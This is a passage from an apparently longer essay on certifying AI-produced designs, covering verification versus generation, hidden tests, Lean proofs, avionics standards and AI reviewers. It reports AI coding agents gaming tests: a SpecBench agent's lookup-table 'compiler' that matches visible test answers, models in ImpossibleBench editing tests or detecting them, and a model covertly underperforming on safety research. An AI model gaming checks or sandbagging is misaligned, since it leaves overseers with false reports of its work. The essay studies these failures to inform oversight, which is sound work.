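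That person could still build the machine and feel the cold air, which would confirm the benefit without any knowledge of the physics. Finding the harms would be much harder, and modern chemists had trouble with that too. When chlorofluorocarbons came into use as coolants around 1930, their developers understood refrigeration well and had shown that the gases didn't burn and were barely toxic. Nobody worked out until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer.

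Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" and says that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." He has given the example of a computer chip, which a buyer can test by running programs on it without knowing how to make one. Christiano gives little argument for most of the disagreements in his reply, and he says his main hopes for AI safety don't depend on this one.

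John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, thinks Christiano is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) considers his keyboard, refrigerator, carpet and other household purchases. He expects that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find flaws he would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws, because buyers don't know to look for them.

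In the comments on the essay, he adds examples closer to engineering. If he hired someone to write part of an app, writing an exact formal specification would take him at least as much work as writing the code. If 100 workers each made one part of an expensive one-off product and it failed, he might never learn whether a particular worker had done the job properly.

The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. One reader replied that when he looked into popular products, he mostly found good features he hadn't noticed. Wentworth's example of a flawed refrigerator also doesn't refute Christiano's comparison, because a buyer who misses a flaw in a refrigerator would find it much harder to build a better one.

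But an approver needs to know how long checking will take, not just whether it is easier than designing. Suppose human engineers would need 10,000 years to come up with a certain program and 1% of that to check it. Christiano would be right that checking is easier, but the approver would still have to wait a century.

Certification exists largely because buyers have the problem Wentworth describes. Patients in 1937 couldn't have known to test their medicine for antifreeze, but specialists can know what to look for. They usually learned this from earlier accidents, though, and a new kind of design may fail in a way that hasn't yet caused an accident.

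### Confirming a flaw and ruling out every flaw

Some of the disagreement arises because "checking" can mean either finding flaws or judging whether a reported flaw is real. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, says that people would struggle to evaluate a whole codebase written by an AI because they are not good at finding every bug. He says they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real if another model points it out.

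For example, a programmer who is told that the counter in the Boeing 787's generator software may overflow can confirm it with one multiplication. Someone asked only to make sure the software is safe has to find the counter first, and then establish that nothing else is wrong.

Certification mostly requires the second job. Suppose a program contains 20 dangerous flaws and reviewers have a 90% chance of finding each one. They will find 18 on average, and may have no trouble confirming any of them. Their chance of finding all 20 is

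0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

For a 90% chance of finding them all, they would have to detect each flaw 99.5% of the time.

One example can show that a design is flawed, but showing that it has no flaws means covering every situation it could meet. In an extreme case from mathematics, writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

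Christiano responds to examples like this by saying that a checker doesn't have to accept every program. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the checker can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Avionics certifiers already send back code that doesn't trace to a requirement. This policy keeps checking feasible, but it would also exclude superhuman designs whose advantage comes from doing something nobody can explain.

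Sometimes the designer can supply extra information that makes the general claim easy to check. The list of balanced forces in the safe theorem does this for a ductile frame, and a machine-checked proof can do something similar for a program.

Drug regulators require evidence that a drug helps patients on average. This is a weaker requirement than proof that it never harms anyone, which would be impossible for almost any drug.

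### What a strong search does to a test

AI designers often produce many candidates, test them all and submit the best. This makes a good score less impressive than it would be if they had tested only one.

Suppose an AI generates 1,000 candidates whose true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test isn't perfect, so each score is the true quality plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the middle, so the winner's score is about

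3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6

Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they also contribute equally to the winning score. The winner's true quality is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 of its score is error.

| Candidates tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

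The search is still worthwhile, because the winner's true quality keeps rising. The risk is that an approver will mistake the score for the true quality. If a design is safe only when its quality is at least 3, a candidate that scored 4.6 has about a 16% chance of being safe.

A better test helps a lot. Averaging four tests with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error. The top scorer of 1,000 designs then scores about 3.6 and has a true quality of about 2.9. Running the same flawed test four times wouldn't help, because a design that benefited from the flaw once would benefit every time.

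This calculation also assumes a relatively harmless kind of test error. Suppose instead that 1 candidate in 10,000 exploits a loophole and gets a perfect score regardless of its quality. A developer who tests 100 candidates has only a 1% chance of finding one, and the winner's true quality will be about 1.8. A developer who tests 100,000 is almost certain to find at least one and will choose it. Its true quality will be 0 on average, no better than a candidate picked at random. The same test that was adequate for choosing among 100 candidates is almost useless for choosing among 100,000.

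### When programs pass only the visible tests

Researchers can measure this problem by hiding some tests from the developer. The evaluation gap is the share of visible tests a design passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. If a program passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, the gap is 35 percentage points. Both sets have to come from the same specification, or the gap might only reflect new requirements in the hidden tests.

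*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each covering one feature, as often as they liked. A set of hidden tests combined features as a real user would. For example, the visible tests for a database covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

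The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the gap was often large and tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The gap never exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on some tasks over 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

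In the most striking case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates C programs into machine code. The agent worked out in advance what each visible test program should output and stored the answers in a table. Its 2,900-line "compiler" looked up these answers instead of compiling the programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

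Deliberate tricks like this were rare. Much more often, the agent had written features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking". That seems too strong, because the hidden tests are also harder, and an honest programmer of limited skill would do worse on them too. Whether the agent meant to cheat matters less to an approver than the fact that the visible score overstates how well the software works.

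More searching didn't reliably close the gap. In an earlier study, included as an appendix, the same team had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips and then measured whether a full training run also got faster. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26 percentage points after 10 rounds of search to 58 after 100.

The team also tested a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler had already passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs. It passed 98% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83% of the hidden ones. In nearly all of the failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The established suite contained only valid programs, so it couldn't reveal this problem. That omission probably hadn't mattered much before, because people who write compilers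 normally make them reject invalid programs anyway.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested what a model does when the tests contradict the instructions. They altered existing coding tasks so that, for instance, the instructions say a function should return 2 but a test expects 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong. No program that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass meant the model had cheated.

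OpenAI's GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the realistic software tasks in which one test had been changed and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one changed test. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a model cheats on a task it can do honestly. They also depended heavily on the instructions. On puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the software tasks with contradictory tests, the rate fell from 54% to 9% when the model could hand the problem to a person. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date, but newer models have the same incentive to satisfy the test.

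A designer may also withhold effort or information, as OpenAI found with one of its own models in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

The lookup-table compiler would not have passed avionics certification. SpecBench had an average of 59 visible tests for programs averaging 19,500 lines, and nobody had to read the code before it was scored. A reviewer tracing the code to its requirements would have found a huge table of answers that matched no requirement. The separate database features would have been harder to spot, since each one met its own requirement.

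### Defenses already in use

Certification regimes developed several defenses against people who make their own work look better than it is, intentionally or not. Most of these defenses should also work against an AI.

In drug trials, investigators have to choose the main outcome before they see the results. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing on any one outcome, its developer could raise that chance to 40% by measuring 20 unrelated outcomes and reporting the best. The ISIS-2 investigators illustrated the danger by dividing their patients by star sign and finding that aspirin seemed to do slight harm to people born under Gemini or Libra.

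Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 large American trials on preventing or treating heart disease published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only 2 of 25 did so among those published later, when investigators had to register that outcome in advance. Medicine changed in other ways over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Registration also doesn't help if the outcome is a bad choice, as extra heartbeats would have been in the arrhythmia trial.

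Blinding means that patients, doctors or the people who assess results don't know who received the drug. In 2012, Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the outcome. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Blinding matters most when assessing the outcome requires judgment, and less when the outcome is a death or the breaking load of a steel joint.

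Withholding tests from the developer is the most direct way to counter a strong search. If the approver gives the winner of the 1,000 candidates a new test with independent errors, its score will average 2.3, its true quality. This works well only once, because a developer who can keep resubmitting will eventually pass, as with the reactor software.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes rules for software written by AI agents. A separate verifier writes its first set of checks from the specification and finalizes them before it sees the code. When the program fails, the builder gets an example of the failure but not the test. The builder still learns something from each example, so Sion and April limit the number of rounds. They also warn that the verifier may misread the specification and reject a correct program. Avionics developers generally don't hide tests from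 programmers and rely more on reviews and coverage, so withholding tests would be a useful addition to their methods when an AI writes the software.

In structural engineering, a checker independently works out the forces from the drawings, preferably without looking at the designer's calculations, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake. The sinking of the Sleipner A platform shows how valuable this can be. Its concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord on August 23, 1991, during a test before the deck was added. The designers' computer model had divided a critical part of the structure too coarsely and underestimated the shear forces there by 47%. After the accident, engineers did a more careful analysis, which predicted failure at a depth of 62 meters, close to the 65 meters at which the base had failed.

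That recalculation cost a tiny fraction of what the platform did, which strongly supports Christiano's side. But the engineers who did it already knew that something had failed and roughly where. Recalculation also can't reveal an error in a theory that the designer and the checker share. Engineers shared such a flawed theory when Moisseiff designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

### When the answer key is wrong

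All of these defenses assume that the approver can recognize a right answer. That becomes less certain as AI designers improve.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists around the world. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less, and each had a definite answer that was hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and ordinary software tools, answered 49 correctly.

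At first the model appeared to have made several more mistakes. When the researchers looked into these with the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these errors, their solutions all agreed with the model's.

Wrong answer keys seem to be common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 230 physics questions from a well-known expert-written exam. The audit rejected 98 of them and attributed the problem to the exam in 86 cases, the grading in 4 and the model in 8. After the corrections, one OpenAI model's average score rose from 47% to 79%. The audit also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in a second set, on condensed matter theory.

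When an AI disagrees with the official answer, an approver can't assume that the AI is wrong. Suppose that an AI is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions and the official answers are wrong on 50 others. They will disagree 70 times, and the AI will be right in 50 of those cases. An approver who always trusts the official answers will reject 50 correct results, while one who always trusts the AI will accept 20 wrong ones, any of which could lead to a bridge collapse in structural certification. Neither rule is good enough, so somebody has to investigate each disagreement.

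The physicists managed this because they could follow the calculation once they knew where to look. They might not have managed it for a problem that no human could solve. Investigating disagreements also can't reveal a mistake that the AI and the answer key share. Such a mistake is more likely if the AI learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key.

### How far each position survives

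Christiano's claim holds up well if "easier" means that checking takes less ingenuity. Doctors who could never have invented aspirin could count the deaths in ISIS-2, and the physicists could recognize their own mistakes. The claim is much weaker if "easier" means faster or cheaper. A drug trial can take years and cost over $100 million, whereas an AI may soon propose a plausible molecule in an afternoon.

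Yudkowsky's claim was about plans that would change the whole world, made by an AI that might be trying to deceive the people checking them. Most certified designs have a narrower purpose. For example, engineers could measure how NASA's evolved antenna performed in every direction that mattered without knowing why each bend was there. His argument is stronger for designs whose effects spread widely or take decades to appear, as the coolants' did, because nobody can measure all of those effects before approval.

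Wentworth's point seems the most important for certification. The reviewers of the 787 battery and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge were competent, and the designers weren't trying to fool them. The reviewers missed the danger because they didn't know what to ask. But his skepticism about checking in general goes too far. Airliners are also complicated products that passengers can't evaluate, and decades of specialist checking and accident investigation have made them very safe. Specialists learned much of what they know from designs that failed after approval.

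## Can a machine-checked proof replace human understanding?

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical argument in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Someone first writes the statement to be proved in Lean's language. A person or an AI then supplies a proof of any length, and Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks each step.

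Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so call the two numbers 2k and 2m. The main step of the proof is

2k + 2m = 2(k + m)

To accept the step 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), the proof checker's kernel only has to confirm that it follows from the distributive law. If the right side were 2(k × m), no rule would produce that step and the kernel would reject the proof. A long proof may contain many millions of steps, but each one is about this simple.

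The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so an approver doesn't have to trust the author or know why the author chose those steps. Repeated attempts don't help a dishonest author either. A flawed program will eventually pass a random test if its developer submits enough versions, but a sound checker will never accept a false statement, because no valid proof of it exists. An accepted proof also covers every case in the statement, not just the cases somebody tested.

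Machine-checked proofs used to be rare because they took so much human work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at 500,000 lines and 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

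### Theorems accepted before anyone could explain them

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to find out whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that the time needed always grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the time for OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). As n grows, that exponent shrinks relative to n, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for any such c.

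Both refutations have Lean versions. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts." Cook (2026) reported a simpler argument in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month after the companies' announcements.

In November the same two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about two similar formulas. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but the work of computing the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows. The theorem means no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of every large table. *Claude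 Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof takes up 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean. The company released it before any mathematician had read it through.

On November 20, after working with Claude, the Anthropic number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that there was no paper, only Lean code and a four-page announcement. The code has 17 million lines. One independent checker checked all of it in under half an hour, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the theorem in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and said they looked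 forward to mathematicians explaining the ideas in the proof.

Machines are probably already better than human readers at judging whether a long argument is valid. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used AI agents to formalize a result whose original proof covers thousands of journal pages, and found a problem in one of the published arguments. Understanding can also come after acceptance. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture, another of OpenAI's theorems, since about 2009 and found its write-up almost unreadable. About three weeks later, after intensive study with colleagues and an AI, she was lecturing on it. An approver might reasonably accept a design based on a checked proof and leave the explanation for later, provided the proof was about the right thing.

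### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that it works. The company's specification requires only that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Lean would correctly accept the proof.

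The obvious repairs don't all work. If the input is 3, 1, 3:

| Specification | Wrong output it still allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order, and every number in it comes from the input | An empty list |
| It is in order, and the same numbers appear in both lists | 1, 3 |
| It is in order, and each number appears as often as in the input | None |

Even the last specification doesn't limit how long the program takes or stop it from sending the list to a stranger. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, by Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026), addresses such gaps in software for Scania trucks. A module can provably compute the right output and still call a function in another module that it should never touch, because the call may not affect anything the specification mentions. The researchers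 wrote 17 extra rules, based partly on faults they had seen in code written by language models. One rule allows a module to call only approved outside functions. They suggest that such rules may not need to be explicit when experienced engineers write the code, presumably because those engineers follow them anyway.

In a small trial, two popular language models wrote truck modules that passed all the checks. In a larger 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, models given a formal specification had to write both the program and the proof. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, and 27% in Lean. Such results date quickly, and today's models would surely do much better. When models had to write the specification themselves, in another 2025 benchmark called VERINA, the best general-purpose model produced a fully adequate one only about half the time.

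Incomplete statements still occur with much stronger models. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, examines the large set of results that OpenAI released in October. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but anyone who treated the presence of Lean code as a mark of approval would have been wrong about those theorems.

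### Statement, environment and checker

A verified system can fail because its specification is wrong, because its surroundings differ from the model in the proof, or because the checker has a bug. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three systems for running software across many computers, all with machine-checked proofs, and found 16. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, where the real environment broke the proof's assumptions. Three were in specifications and two in verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols. The proofs had worked very well for what they covered, and the remaining bugs were in the parts that still depended on people.

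#### Errors in the statement

Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is much more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

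A short statement can also depend on many definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because experts had already vetted Lean's version of it. Someone would have to check around 5,600 lines of definitions to read the statement about finite simple groups properly. As of mid-November, the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Engineering would usually be more like this second case, since no library contains a vetted definition of a safe landing, for example.

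Approvers must also check that the proof and the accompanying explanation are about the same design. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. The theorem is still supported by the argument Lean checked, but the written argument could contain an error. An AI could similarly submit a verified flight program with a readable account of how it works, and the proof would be no evidence that the account is correct.

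#### Errors in the model of the environment

The consultant John Cook looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone program. Cook recalls in *Automation and Validation* that the software's guarantee held only for objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, and he points out that aircraft that behaved so perfectly wouldn't need collision avoidance.

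A less obvious failure occurred in Wi-Fi security, where researchers had proved that the procedure by which a device and a router agree on a secret key was secure. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset a counter and exposed the traffic. The key stayed secret, as the researchers had proved, but their proof didn't model when a device installs a key. Many experts had studied the procedure for over a decade without noticing this gap, so a regulator with a few months could easily miss one like it.

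#### Errors in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of numbers. The proof, which he produced with AI assistance, exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. An independent checker called nanoda accepted it too. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs and the proof happened to get past both. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

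Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades, took the episode as a sign that independent checkers add little (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). He knew of no case of one catching an error that a kernel missed. That seems too pessimistic here, because the version of nanoda that accepted Kumar's proof was a week old. Its developer had already fixed the bug, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof.

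Bugs outside the kernel also matter. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying checkmarks beside a short, nonsensical proof because of a fault in a routine that splits text.

Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a machine-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler could still break it, so they made a second version in another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner, who led the work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

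Checker errors now look like the smallest of the three problems. Every proof relies on the same checker, so thousands of people have a reason to look for flaws in it and fix them. A specification for one company's flight software gets far less attention, and a mistake in it will usually affect only that product.

### How avionics gives credit for proofs

Aviation already accepts mathematical proof as evidence. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, lets developers use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests. They must write the requirements in a notation with an exact meaning and justify every assumption in the analysis. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true. Developers normally measure structural coverage from tests. If a proof replaces those tests, they must show in another way that the requirements are complete and that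 the program contains no unexplained code. They still have to test the program on the real hardware. Airbus used proofs in place of some low-level tests for the A380.

For a superhuman program, a machine-checked proof would be most valuable for connecting the layers of requirements. Reviewers might be unable to see why thousands of low-level requirements for the ground spoilers together satisfy the high-level ones, but a proof could establish that they do.

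The proof's worth would depend on what the high-level requirement specifies. The AI-written code that averages wheel-speed readings, and so delays the spoilers, meets a requirement that they only rise after the wheels spin up. If they must rise within two-tenths of a second, the proof will fail whenever the averaging takes longer than that, and the engineers will discover the delay. Somebody has to know enough about landings to include the time limit.

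Proof strengthens the part of avionics certification that was already strongest, checking that code matches its requirements. For MCAS, a proof would only have confirmed that the software did what Boeing specified. Proof is more useful when an AI writes the code, because it can check code that people no longer have the time or ability to read. But engineers who don't read the code also won't find other problems by chance, as Verocel's staff did. They might find some of these problems while writing formal requirements, because they would have to settle questions that ordinary prose leaves vague.

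### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Software is unusually easy to reason about because a program is already a formal object. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to extend proof to AI that acts in the physical world. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect their surroundings
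- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the outputs meet the specification in that world model

The proof may establish a probability instead of a certainty. For a floating wind-turbine foundation, the world model might cover waves, wind and steel, and the specification might be that no mooring line breaks. The verifier would then have to prove that the yearly chance of a break is below some limit, ε, in every sea the model allows. The approver's real risk is larger:

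P(failure) ≤ ε + P(the world model is wrong in a way that matters)

An AI with enough computing power might reduce ε to one in a billion, but if the approver has 1% doubt about the model, the bound on the total risk is still about 1%.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with £59 million in 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a program Dalrymple directed. The program paid for research on languages for writing world models and on trial uses such as running electricity grids. In late 2025 it shifted its emphasis from specialized AI to general tools for modeling and proof. By then it had produced mostly theory and early software, and no regulator is known to have approved a drug, aircraft or structure on the basis of such a guarantee.

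#### No formal model of a patient

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody can write down the rules and starting conditions of the physical world well enough for proofs about it to give strong guarantees. Biology supports this view. In 2012, Karr and colleagues at Stanford published the first computer model of a whole cell, a bacterium with only 525 genes. The model was 79% accurate at predicting which genes the bacterium needed to survive. A human has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and trillions of interacting cells.

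AI may well produce much better models, but researchers can check a model of the body only by comparing it with real bodies. For a drug unlike any other, that comparison would amount to a clinical trial. A model of society would be even harder to check, partly because people disagree about which outcomes count as harm. The objection is weaker for structures, because engineers have reliable laws of mechanics. Even so, a proof based on the theory of 1939 would have led engineers to approve the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940.

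#### Proving less

Supporters of the proposal can reply that a useful guarantee doesn't require a model of everything. A world model can leave uncertain things open and require the proof to hold for every possibility, and a specification can cover a single hazard. For the pain pump, it might be

dose delivered in any four-hour period ≤ the limit

To prove this, an engineer needs a model of the pump's software, motor and clock, but not of the patient. A doctor still has to choose the limit, as doctors already do for unverified pumps. The proof would have exposed the overdose that Vašíček and colleagues found, and it would work just as well for a superhuman control program whose code no one could follow.

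This reply seems right for programs and devices with a few clear hazards that engineers can measure at the device itself, but it leaves open whether the design does any good. A pump that never delivers painkiller satisfies the dose limit, just as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. The engineer also has to prove that the pump delivers doses when it should. For a new drug, there may be no narrow property worth proving. Chemists could perhaps prove that a molecule fits its target, but the antibody TGN1412 bound the protein its designers intended and nearly killed six people.

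## Can other AI systems do the reviewing?

An approver who can't follow a superhuman design could ask a second AI to look for flaws in it. The second AI could read every line of a program and might be as capable as the AI that wrote it, but it might also make the same mistakes. Certification regimes require human reviewers to be independent for the same reason.

A drug company designs and pays for its own trials, but FDA statisticians receive the data on individual patients and can redo the analysis. In avionics, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do the checking for 30 of its 71 objectives at Level A and 5 of 62 at Level C. For a grandstand or concert hall, the Eurocode calls for a checker from a separate organization. A general software standard, IEEE 1012, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence.

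These rules cover who the reviewers are and who pays them. A second review adds less when both reviewers miss the same faults.

### Two reviewers who each miss 10%

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of a design's faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of the faults will get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss the same faults, 10% will get past both, and the second review adds nothing.

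Reviewers can overlap heavily without ever speaking to each other, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose 90% of the faults are easy, and each reviewer misses 2% of those. The other 10% are hard, and each reviewer misses 82% of them. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but the share that both miss is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%

Even ten such reviewers would together miss 1.4% of the faults, which is more than two reviewers with unrelated misses.

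### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the late 1970s, researchers proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. The calculated benefit depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes Knight and Leveson's 1984 test of that assumption.

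Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification and told them not to discuss the programs. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed its own set of 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

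Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not at a computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a line, others forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

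Voting would still have helped. An average program failed about 700 times in the million tests. In a group of three picked at random, two or more would have failed on the same test about 37 times, or 19 times less often. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about once, so anyone who multiplied the failure rates would have overestimated the group's reliability more than thirtyfold. The experiment covered only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that other programs might behave differently.

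*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and that people are experimenting with the idea again. But AI models may well be more alike than the 27 students were. Tan cites two studies from 2025. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that their errors overlapped substantially. The overlap was high among the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which suggests that one superhuman AI may be a poor check on another.

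*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five AI models find flaws in cryptographic schemes, such as methods of encrypting data. The models tried to break 49 schemes that researchers already knew how to break. The best model broke 42 and the worst 32. Together they broke 46, four more than the best model alone. If their misses had been unrelated, there would have been only about a 4% chance of even one scheme surviving all five models, but three did. Three of the five models came from Anthropic, which may have increased the overlap in what they missed.

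### A fresh verifier and 46 planted faults

Sion and April studied the most obvious way to use an AI reviewer, which is to have one AI write a program and another test it. They distinguish four gaps between what people want and what the software does in use:

| Gap | Between | What can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people want and the specification | Human approval of what the builder must demonstrate |
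| Conformance | The specification and the program | Verification |
| Evaluation | The tests the builder can see and the specification | Tests hidden from the builder |
| Model | The assumed conditions of use and the real ones | Experience in service |

The pain pump's requirements set no limit on basal flow, so a verifier that only compared the program with the specification would not have closed that gap.

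In the proposed scheme, the builder writes the program, the verifier produces evidence about it, and a person decides whether to release it. The verifier reports faults but never repairs them, because repairing them would make it a second builder with the same incentives as the first. For the same reason, nobody should reward the verifier when a program passes.

The researchers tried this on three small web services. They wrote the first, and AI models from Mistral and Alibaba wrote the others. Each service came with a correct program and a set of planted faults, 46 in all, each a small change that still passed the visible tests. The builder was Claude Sonnet 5.5. One verifier was the same model in a fresh context, so it couldn't see the builder's conversation or tests, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers ran each service five times.

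| Source of the tests | Planted faults detected | Tests that wrongly failed a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and code together | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification first and then code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and then code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

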